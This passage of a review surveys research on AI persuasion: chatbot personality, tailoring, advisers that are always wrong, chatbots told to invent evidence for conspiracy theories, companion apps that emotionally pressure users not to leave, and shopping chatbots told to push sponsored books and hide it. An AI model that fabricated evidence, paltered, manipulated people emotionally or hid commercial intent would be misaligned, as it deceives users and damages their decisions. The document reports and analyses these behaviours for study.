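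The large effect of conscientiousness may have little to do with personality. The conscientious answers averaged 208 words and the careless ones 141, and the extra words included exact cooking times and alternative ingredients. A cook has good reason to prefer these details over an instruction to boil spaghetti until "it's not crunchy". Completeness was also one of the five qualities in the credibility score.

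The anxious answers kept adding "okay?" and expressed worry about each step of the recipe, so readers may have responded to them much as they respond to hedging. The main test of agreeableness compared a kind version with a dismissive one, so it can't show whether kindness adds credibility or rudeness reduces it, relative to an ordinary answer.

### Does a personality change what people do?

A credibility rating doesn't show whether people would act on an answer, so Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) also asked for a decision in *The Bots of Persuasion*. They had 360 people chat for three minutes with one of eight GPT-4o chatbots collecting donations for an invented wildlife charity. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then said how much of an imaginary €10 they would donate.

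Donations did not differ significantly between the eight chatbots. The pessimistic chatbots made people feel worse and seemed less trustworthy and less competent, yet they raised slightly more money than the optimistic ones, a difference of borderline significance.

This is awkward for designers who want to raise donations by raising trust. Among all the participants, each extra point of perceived trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and competence by 0.37. If trust and competence caused the extra giving, and nothing else mattered, pessimistic chatbots should have raised less by

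(0.22 × 0.97) + (0.37 × 0.92) ≈ €0.55

Since they didn't, trust and competence may not increase donations that much. Or sadness about the animals may have raised donations by more than the loss of trust lowered them, which would be close to the emotional pressure that some companion apps use.

The chatbots' personalities also affected what they said. Rational ones cited statistics and emotional ones told stories. The researchers had told all of them to make up realistic material. In a separate check, people correctly identified whether a chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic 89 percent of the time, but whether it was authoritative or submissive only 59 percent of the time, so the experiment is a weak test of whether sounding authoritative works.

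### Does it help to know who the user is?

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from a debating experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 900 people debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents of each kind received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation of the person they were debating.

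People's odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22 percent higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. Having the information did not make human debaters detectably more persuasive.

The 81 percent figure combines the effect of replacing a human with an AI and the effect of giving the AI personal data. Dividing the two results separates out the effect of the data:

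1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The odds were about 49 percent higher with tailored GPT-4 than with untailored GPT-4. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but the researchers withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The plausible range runs from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher, so the experiment doesn't establish that tailoring helped.

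Larger studies found little benefit from tailoring. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had about 85 times as many participants, tailoring added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Yazan and colleagues describe election experiments in which Lin and others found no significant difference between chatbots that personalised and those that did not. Personalisation had looked like the most effective strategy before the researchers added that comparison. The DebunkBot experiment doesn't show whether tailoring helps, because its chatbot tailored every conversation about a conspiracy theory.

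Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested tailoring with real donations, using social media posts rather than conversations. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six appeals for cancer charities, written by people or by GPT-4.5, and could donate any part of a 10-cent bonus. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and others were tailored to a different sort of person.

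In the first experiment, tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, a tailored appeal received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average and a generic one 11.1 percent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Both experiments used the same AI-written posts, but the second had new human writers, who wrote their tailored appeals for people like themselves. Their posts may explain why tailoring did better in the second experiment, although the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI writers in how much tailoring helped.

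People rated the AI's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones in either experiment, but they rated posts aimed at the wrong audience less persuasive. A designer with unreliable data about users could therefore do worse by tailoring messages than by keeping them generic.

### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict much less when a tailored AI is compared with an untailored one. Salvi and colleagues' estimate for that comparison is uncertain enough to be consistent with a very small benefit, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Even if the true benefit is small, some small experiments will find a large one by chance.

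Another possible explanation, that tailoring works only on people whose opinions are weak enough to change, has little support. Tailored GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans on topics where opinions were weak or moderate, but not where they were strongest. The estimate for the strongest opinions was still a 64 percent increase in the odds, with a very wide margin of error, so there is little evidence of a real difference between the topics. In the flood-barrier experiment, nobody had an opinion to begin with, yet tailoring made the neutral assistant less persuasive.

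The type of personal data may matter too. Yazan and colleagues cite Teeny and Matz's argument that people respond to tailoring only when it concerns something they care about, so tailoring to moral values or personality might work better than tailoring to age or education. The experiments described here mostly used demographic data, so they don't rule this out.

Message length could also affect how much tailoring helps. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and Caffier and colleagues' posts had at most 280 characters. Knowing something about the reader could help a writer choose the best argument for such a short message. A chatbot with a whole conversation can cover several concerns and respond to whatever the user says, so even an "untailored" one adapts to some extent. In the flood-barrier experiment, tailoring could only change the framing,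 because the researchers had already chosen the arguments. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it in an experiment that varies message length and access to personal data separately.

### Responding to the user's body

A system can also adapt to how the user is reacting at that moment. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the headset passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot. For the first two conversations, participants didn't know this was possible.

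During those two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position 53 percent of the time when it had the data and 26 percent when it didn't. These large differences suggest that reactions may be more useful than demographics.

But the chatbot with the data also had extra instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68 percent of its replies compared with 92 percent. People may simply have found statements more persuasive than repeated questions. A comparison group whose chatbot received the same instructions with made-up readings would help show whether the actual data mattered.

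### A companion that changes its mind

By writing another set of instructions, a designer can also add a second agent that appears to be persuaded. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had one agent argue for healthier eating in a text chat with a human participant and a second agent called Yuu. Yuu expressed doubts for two turns and then, in some versions, agreed in the third. The researchers hoped to produce *conformity*, the tendency to adopt the views or behaviour of others.

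The experiment had 480 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Two of the three groups with Yuu first had a friendly five-turn chat with it about a habit such as sleep or exercise. A fourth group talked only to the persuader. The table compares each group's change in attitude on a five-point scale with the fourth group's, using figures calculated from the differences Sasaki and Inaba report.

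| Yuu's behaviour | Change compared with having no companion | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, after a friendly chat | +0.27 | No |
| Persuaded, without a friendly chat | −0.16 | No |
| Never persuaded, after a friendly chat | −0.36 | Yes |

A companion who stayed unconvinced made people harder to persuade, which is the experiment's clearest result. When the companion, Yuu, had chatted with the participant first, persuasion worked much better if Yuu was persuaded than if it wasn't, but the experiment doesn't show that a persuaded Yuu worked better than no companion.

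When participants reviewed the conversation and rated each of their own messages, their acceptance of the advice rose sharply at the turn where Yuu gave in. Some of that rise looks like conformity, but some of it only reversed the effect of Yuu's doubts, which seem to have held participants' acceptance down in the first two turns.

The friendly chat improved the result when Yuu was persuaded, which supports the idea that familiarity helps. But the chat also gave people five more turns of conversation about healthy habits, and those who talked only to the persuader had no such chat. Giving them one would show whether the benefit came from Yuu or from the extra conversation.

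Yuu came to agree with the persuader because its instructions changed in the third turn, regardless of what the persuader had just said, so its agreement was no evidence that the argument was good. The drivers' association could similarly give its chatbot a companion that starts in favour of the road closure and always ends against it.

### What style can do when the arguments stay the same

The flood-barrier study came closest of these experiments to holding the arguments constant. Adding either warmth or tailoring still removed more than half of the assistant's effect on confidence in the experts. No style did better than the plain version, and about the same number of decisions changed after each of the four. Style can evidently weaken an argument, but there is little sign that it can make up for a poor one.

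The interaction also makes testing harder. A company that tested warmth and tailoring separately would have dropped both, without learning that together they did about as well as the plain assistant. A company that tested only the warm, tailored version might have credited those features with persuasion the arguments could have achieved alone. Testing all four combinations, and measuring decisions as well as opinions, would avoid both mistakes.

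Keeping the arguments constant is also harder in a real product. Yazan and colleagues added warmth through instructions after the arguments had been written. They cite research showing that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, so a friendlier chatbot may also give users worse information.

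## Can people tell when a persuasive AI is wrong?

A friendly chatbot that gives worse information can do harm because its users mostly don't notice. In recent experiments, people with an adviser that was always wrong learned to rely on it less only when the researchers showed them the right answers. Chatbots also raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as they lowered it. Truth has an advantage in some conditions, chiefly when the person already knows the right answer and is sure of it.

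### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn how far to believe a chatbot they use repeatedly. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two options, one of them correct, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", who they knew might not always be correct. The advisor was usually a language model told to persuade them of an assigned answer and allowed to lie.

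On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question, grouped by the adviser's record on the first four.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
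|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | One they were sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | One they were sure of and had right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 adults) | One they were sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
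| 4, human adviser (123 adults) | One they were sure about | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

In the third experiment, the adviser argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, regardless of how good its earlier advice had been. With feedback, an adviser that had been helpful until then talked 67 percent of people out of a right answer, compared with 21 percent for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the helpful adviser and 48 percent for the always-wrong one. That difference could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that the adviser's record made no difference when people got no feedback.

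The percentages in different rows are hard to compare, because people who are unsure may switch anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated how often that would happen:

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

In the first experiment, people were on average 21 percent confident in their answer to the fifth question, so about 40 percent would have switched by chance. In the third, they were 95 percent confident, and only about 3 percent would have switched by chance. The 48 percent who gave up a right answer they were sure of is therefore more striking than the 89 percent in the second experiment.

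### One trial, step by step

One of the questions was whether a bath full to the brim, with a large block of ice floating in it, will overflow when the ice melts. It won't, because floating ice already pushes aside its own weight in water. In the third experiment, a trial with this question would run as follows, though the adviser's argument here is invented.

1. The participant answers that the bath won't overflow and is 95 percent confident.
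2. The participant discusses four other questions with the adviser, which argues for the wrong answer each time.
3. The software picks the bath question because it is the participant's most confident right answer. It assigns the model the answer that the bath will overflow.
4. The participant opens the conversation by explaining their answer. The adviser replies that this is a common thought, but part of the ice sits above the surface, so melting adds water that wasn't in the bath before.
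5. After up to five minutes, the participant chooses again and gives a new confidence rating.
6. Participants in the feedback group then see the correct answer.

Feedback on the bath question comes too late to affect the choice, so any difference between the groups must come from what people learned about the adviser on the first four questions.

### Why earned credibility needs outside feedback

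Earned credibility comes from experience of how a system has performed, which a conversation alone may not provide. The participant was confident in each of their first four answers, but two were wrong.

| Participant's first answer | Adviser that is always right | Adviser that is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (two questions) | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Wrong (two questions) | Disagrees | Agrees |

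Each adviser agrees twice and disagrees twice, so a participant who never sees the correct answers can tell the advisers apart only by judging their arguments, which is hard without already knowing the answer. Participants who are talked out of a right answer will presumably also remember the adviser as having helped them.

People had some sense of when the adviser was wrong. On the first four questions of the third experiment, those without feedback switched to its answer 81 percent of the time when it was true and 48 percent when it was false. Yet although people with the always-wrong adviser resisted more of its claims, they trusted it no less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That caution was reasonable, since 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least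 90 percent confidence were wrong.

Feedback worked mainly by reducing trust. In the fourth experiment, AI advisers won 83 percent of disagreements on the first question, before they had any track record, so a good record could do little to increase trust. The effect of feedback was also limited. In the first experiment, people saw the adviser proved wrong four times in a row and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent of them still took its advice on a question they were unsure about.

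They also couldn't tell why the adviser had been wrong. They thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes and that somebody had told it to mislead them. A resident who catches the drivers' association's chatbot in a false claim could assume it was an honest mistake and keep listening.

The sessions were short, and participants earned nothing for right answers. The researchers had also picked questions that people often get wrong. Users may judge a chatbot more accurately over months, or when a mistake costs them money.

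### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theory

In everyday life, people hear false claims they have some reason to believe. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) adapted the DebunkBot method to such claims in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and accepted only people whose belief was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. An AI fact-checker with web access rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

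| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

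The researchers had told all five chatbots that they could invent evidence. Neither arguing for the theories nor arguing against them had a consistent advantage. GPT-5.2, which received the same instructions, mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

People who talked to the misleading version of GPT-4o also rated it more favorably. With the safeguards removed, its arguments scored 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the version that argued against the theory. People found the misleading version more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. One likely reason is that they had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them. People rated the two versions about equally biased.

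The results for ratings are less robust than the results for changes in belief. When Costello and colleagues combined all four of their studies and left out chatbots that hadn't followed instructions, the chatbots that argued against the theories got the higher ratings.

### What an instruction to be accurate changes

In another of the studies, the researchers withdrew the permission to invent evidence and told standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, false claims fell to 5.9 percent and it raised belief by only 4.6 points, but it still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against one.

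The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8 percent of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began to present the facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, it did argue for the theory, but with about 64 percent of its earlier effect, or roughly 7.6 points. Combining the two gives

(0.852 × 7.6) − (0.148 × 14.4) ≈ 4.3 points

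which is close to the measured 4.6. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments explain slightly more of the drop than the model's failure to take its assigned side. The researchers ran the accuracy study separately from the one with the ordinary instructions, so the comparison is not a randomised one.

The 7.6 points show that true statements can also mislead. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. For example, the drivers' association's chatbot could truthfully report that takings on a street fell by 8 percent in the year it closed to cars, but leave out that they had also fallen by 8 percent the year before. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find nothing wrong. Even without the accuracy instruction, belief rose by about 11 points in the quarter of GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims.

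### Correcting the record afterwards

After talking to a misleading chatbot, everyone read that it might have used false information, then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the first one's false claims one by one. In the study with the safeguards removed, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points less convinced than when they started. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 and then fell to 10.

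So people don't cling to what a chatbot has just told them. But the second chatbot had the full transcript and the first one's instructions, and its correction came within minutes. Ordinary users rarely get such a correction, and the experiment doesn't show how well one would work after someone had believed the claim for a month. The correction also came from outside the conversation, like the feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

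### Does a false argument feel like a lie?

People who could sense that something was wrong might know when to look for a correction. After the last conversation, Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that somebody had told the adviser to argue for wrong answers. To participants without feedback, the always-wrong adviser seemed no more deceptive than the always-right one in the second experiment, but more deceptive in the third. People did not follow it significantly less on the fifth question in either experiment.

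A persuasive chatbot may also make few false claims for people to notice. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7 percent of a persuasive chatbot's claims passed an accuracy threshold, even though it made almost three times as many claims per message as the chatbots in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In that earlier study, the models and instructions that persuaded most also produced less accurate claims. Newer models may be able to make more claims without the same loss of accuracy, in which case the number of claims would be a poor warning sign.

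### Do people check?

People who can't tell that an answer is wrong can still check it. *The Decision to Verify* tested this with 199 people who answered six questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's answer to each question was already on the screen, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button beside the answer to search the web, or use any other source. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

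Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended on the person. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. People checked right and wrong answers at rates that did not detectably differ.

Opening more web pages didn't predict more right answers either. The researchers chose questions where websites conflict, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many pages give the chatbot's wrong answer, Asian elephants. Participants often stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. Web search may help more with questions where the sources agree.

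People who tended to consult a second AI got more answers right. But individuals did no better on the questions where they used other AI sources more than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of people who seek a second opinion rather than from the second opinion itself.

Half the participants had a warm chatbot that called each question amazing and used emojis. The warmth didn't change how often they checked answers, but after adjustment for traits such as trust, their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants with the neutral chatbot. The effect on agreement across all answers, right and wrong, was not statistically significant. The study may overstate how much people check, since many left when they learned about the browser extension.

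Biswas and Lin counted how often people in real conversations questioned an answer in their next message. Of the replies to checkable answers, 28.7 percent asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer. These challenges were concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, users questioned about 71 percent or more of those answers. Such sceptical conversations were nearly three times as common in technical help as in writing, perhaps because users can see right away when a program won't run.

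The 28.7 percent doesn't measure the share of errors that people catch, because the records don't show which answers were wrong, whether the user's objection was right, or what people looked up elsewhere. The records also leave out answers that nobody replied to. Users who ask the chatbot whether it is sure are only consulting the same source again.

### When truth has an advantage

People may be harder to fool than this. Costello and colleagues cite research showing that people recognise strong arguments and are persuaded more by them than by weak ones, as students with a stake in the razor were in the advertising experiment. If true claims have more and better evidence behind them, they should be more persuasive on average, and the large number of arguments AI can easily produce should help them.

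The weak step in this reasoning is the assumption that a strong argument has a true conclusion. People can judge an argument's strength only from what is in front of them, so a model that is free to invent evidence can make a false claim look well supported. Readers can correctly judge that the evidence would support the conclusion without knowing that it was invented. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI advisers arguing for a wrong answer made false statements in 94 percent of conversations.

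Knowing the subject narrows that gap. Jones and colleagues pooled the trials in which an AI adviser's record was uninformative and estimated how often people would switch at different levels of confidence.

| Confidence in first answer | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong | Truth's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

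The advantage comes almost entirely from people who are both correct and confident, and they were uncommon in these experiments. Only 21 percent of first answers came with at least 90 percent confidence, and 55 percent of those were right, so about 12 percent of first answers (0.21 × 0.55) were both confident and correct. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage because they had recruited only people who were unsure.

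Truth also had an advantage only when the adviser discussed the answer rather than merely stating it. Discussion can expose contradictions in a position. One question was when a jar would be half full if the sourdough starter in it doubled in size daily and filled the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, and advisers told to argue for day 5 gave up in 54 percent of conversations.

That protection may weaken as models improve. GPT-5, the adviser in the fourth experiment, never gave up its position in 702 conversations, but the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then. On the last question in that experiment, human advisers persuaded 65 percent of people when they argued for the truth and 33 percent when they didn't. For GPT-5 the figures were 78 and 63 percent, a difference that fell just short of significance. Jones and colleagues add that a model may argue better for what it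 would have said anyway. If so, it is more persuasive when it argues for what its developers trained it to say, which is usually but not necessarily true.

Chatbots changed what people were willing to say in public more when they argued against a false theory than when they argued for one. Costello and colleagues had participants write an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. After chatbots argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, they raised private belief by more than 20 points but supportive posting by only about 9, and neither model's effect on posting was statistically significant. People may be more careful when a false claim could damage their reputation.

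Large changes of mind were also more often towards the truth. With the safeguards removed from GPT-4o, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one.

### Relying on users to catch errors

Many chatbots leave the final check for errors to the user. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and users question 28.7 percent of both the right and the wrong answers. They would question about 14 of the wrong answers and 273 of the right ones, leaving 36 errors unquestioned. Because some people check everything and others check nothing, those 36 errors would go mostly to the users who don't check.

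Expert users are not a reliable safeguard. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability got more answers right at first but were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better. Satisfaction scores also won't reveal the problem if users like a misleading chatbot as much as an honest one.

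A designer can do more by bringing in outside feedback. A tax assistant could report whether the tax office accepted a return it helped with, and a coding assistant could run the program. Published accuracy figures may also help. In *Source Credibility and Chatbots*, Schmidt (2026) found that people believed many of a chatbot's false statements, and that what they had heard about its accuracy beforehand changed how much they believed. An invented figure would presumably influence them too, so the figure should come from someone other than the chatbot's maker.

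None of this helps much with the subjects that persuasive systems are mostly built for, such as whether to close the city centre to cars, because there is no correct answer to show residents. The designer can at least check the facts the chatbot uses for errors and omissions before any resident sees them.

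## When does persuasive design become manipulation?

A chatbot can say only true things and still treat people unfairly, for instance by leaving out whatever would weaken its case. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers have not settled on one. Their accounts overlap on some clear cases, though, and researchers have found such cases in popular companion apps. European law prohibits only a small part of what is objectionable under most of these accounts.

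### What separates manipulation from persuasion

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call an AI's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it does this by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes a similar distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them.

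El-Sayed and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is damage to someone's reasoning, and manipulation nearly always involves some, even if the person ends up better off. *Outcome harm* is a bad result, which honest persuasion can also cause. For example, someone might follow good advice and give a child a nutritious meal without knowing the child is allergic to it. Honest persuasion and manipulation also mix easily. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and then shame a client about their body.

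The definition doesn't say what it means to damage someone's decision-making. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sets out several answers, each with counterexamples.

One view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides subliminal messages and hypnosis. It misses guilt trips, because a person being guilt-tripped is still thinking. If bypassing reason includes every non-rational influence, then dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation.

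Another view is that manipulation is hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Some philosophers say that only the purpose has to be hidden. But many people would call a teenager who nags for a new phone manipulative, even though the teenager hides neither the nagging nor its purpose.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt or too much attention to a minor point. The account fits Iago's treatment of Othello well, but it doesn't cover nagging, which can be manipulative without misleading anybody.

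The pressure account covers nagging, because it treats manipulation as pressure that makes refusal harder but falls short of coercion. Joel Rudinow combined it with trickery in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers most cases but doesn't explain what the two methods have in common.

Michael Klenk's more recent account focuses on carelessness. On this view, manipulators use a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person a good reason to comply.

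Klenk's idea suits AI systems, which can learn to manipulate when nobody has asked them to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe how this might happen. When developers train a model on people's approval and raters approve of answers that sound authoritative, the model has an incentive to sound that way even when it is wrong. Carroll and colleagues suggest examining whether training gave the system an incentive to change people, whether it acts as though it were planning to, whether people are unaware of its influence, and whether that influence harms them. None of these is easy to measure. To judge harm, for example, researchers have to decide how the person would have changed without the system.

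### A one-sided flood of true facts

Suppose a drivers' association runs a chatbot that makes 37 claims against closing the city centre to cars. All of them are true, but the chatbot mentions nothing in favour of the closure.

| Account | Is this manipulation? |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not if the resident weighs the facts; arguably, if the chatbot relies on the sheer number of them |
| Hidden influence or purpose | Yes, if the resident doesn't know whose case it is making; no, if the association says so |
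| Trickery | Yes, if the selection leaves a false impression |
| Pressure or weakness | Probably not, unless the chatbot keeps going after the resident has had enough |
| Carelessness | Yes, if the association chose this method only because it wins people over |

The trickery account covers paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes.

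Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines a more sympathetic version, in which the persuader sincerely believes the conclusion. Anna is arguing with Bob about abortion. She knows some true facts about foetal development that Bob would count against her position, and she thinks he would be wrong to. So she keeps quiet about them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and sets five conditions for it:

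1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a conclusion.
2. The persuader believes the conclusion is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of true information that the other person might count against it.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it will mislead them.
5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Breakey thinks this is usually wrong. Bob hasn't agreed to hear a filtered case, and Anna has decided for him which evidence he can handle. Her method also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it would stop working if Bob knew about it.

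Anna's one good excuse is lack of time. People can't mention everything, so Breakey allows them to put their strongest points first. The excuse weakens as a conversation gets longer, and it hardly applies to a chatbot that has made 37 claims.

The fifth condition matters most to designers. Jurors know that lawyers argue for one side, and shoppers know that salespeople do. Residents would have reason to expect the same from a chatbot called "Drivers' Association Campaign Assistant", but not from one called "Town Travel Helper", even if the two wrote identical sentences. Breakey warns that persuaders may think their role is obvious when it isn't. A transcript alone can't always show whether a chatbot manipulated someone, because that also depends on what the person had reason to expect.

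Under the second condition, a persuader who doesn't believe the conclusion isn't engaging in rational manipulation in Breakey's sense. An association that privately thought the closure would help shops would fall outside the definition, but its conduct would be harder to defend, since it couldn't claim to be protecting residents from a mistake.

### Companion apps that don't want users to leave

Companion apps such as Replika offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and many earn more the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps.

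| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did it, so a companion app can evidently let users leave.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the character implied that it would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. About 13 percent used the language of physical restraint, and a few ignored the goodbye.

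To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie either wished them well or used one of five tactics. Participants could then leave or stay up to ten more minutes. All five tactics kept people longer. The strongest was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who read that stayed 98 seconds on average and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.2 messages after a polite goodbye. The researchers' figure of "up to 14 times" more engagement seems to refer to messages, since time rose only about sixfold.

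In the statistical analysis, curiosity and anger appeared to keep people in the conversation, while enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were simply being polite. For example, one person whom Jessie had metaphorically grabbed by the arm offered to come back "maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

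Accounts of manipulation disagree about these tactics. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is open pressure, so the hidden-influence account has trouble classifying it as manipulation. It is also trickery if it makes someone feel responsible for a program's feelings. The "one more thing" line is harder to classify because it makes no false claim about feelings and applies little pressure, but it exploits curiosity to override a decision the person has just made. It also provoked the fewest negative reactions, in 4 percent of the sampled conversations, compared with 33 percent for the grabbed arm. Since it was also the most effective tactic, a company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would tend to miss the one that worked best.

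Keeping someone for an extra minute and a half is a small harm. On the three platforms De Freitas and colleagues checked, people also said they were leaving in only 12 to 23 percent of conversations, though more often in long ones. The experiment can't show how pleas to stay affect someone who hears them every night. In another experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it, especially when the language was needy or coercive, so companies have some reason to avoid them.

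### Shopping assistants with something to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book to keep from a real catalogue. They used either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books, chosen at random, as sponsored.

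| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

The last column gives the share of the books people named as promoted that really were, counting people who noticed no bias as zero. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself. The instruction to persuade added 34 percentage points. Telling the model to hide its intent cost it 20 of those points, but also roughly halved the chance of getting caught. (Labelling the sponsored books barely reduced sales of them, which is a problem for disclosure.)

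The chatbot's persuasion seems to have left participants little worse off. They could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were as good as the others on average, whereas a real sponsor may pay most to promote products that wouldn't sell on their merits.

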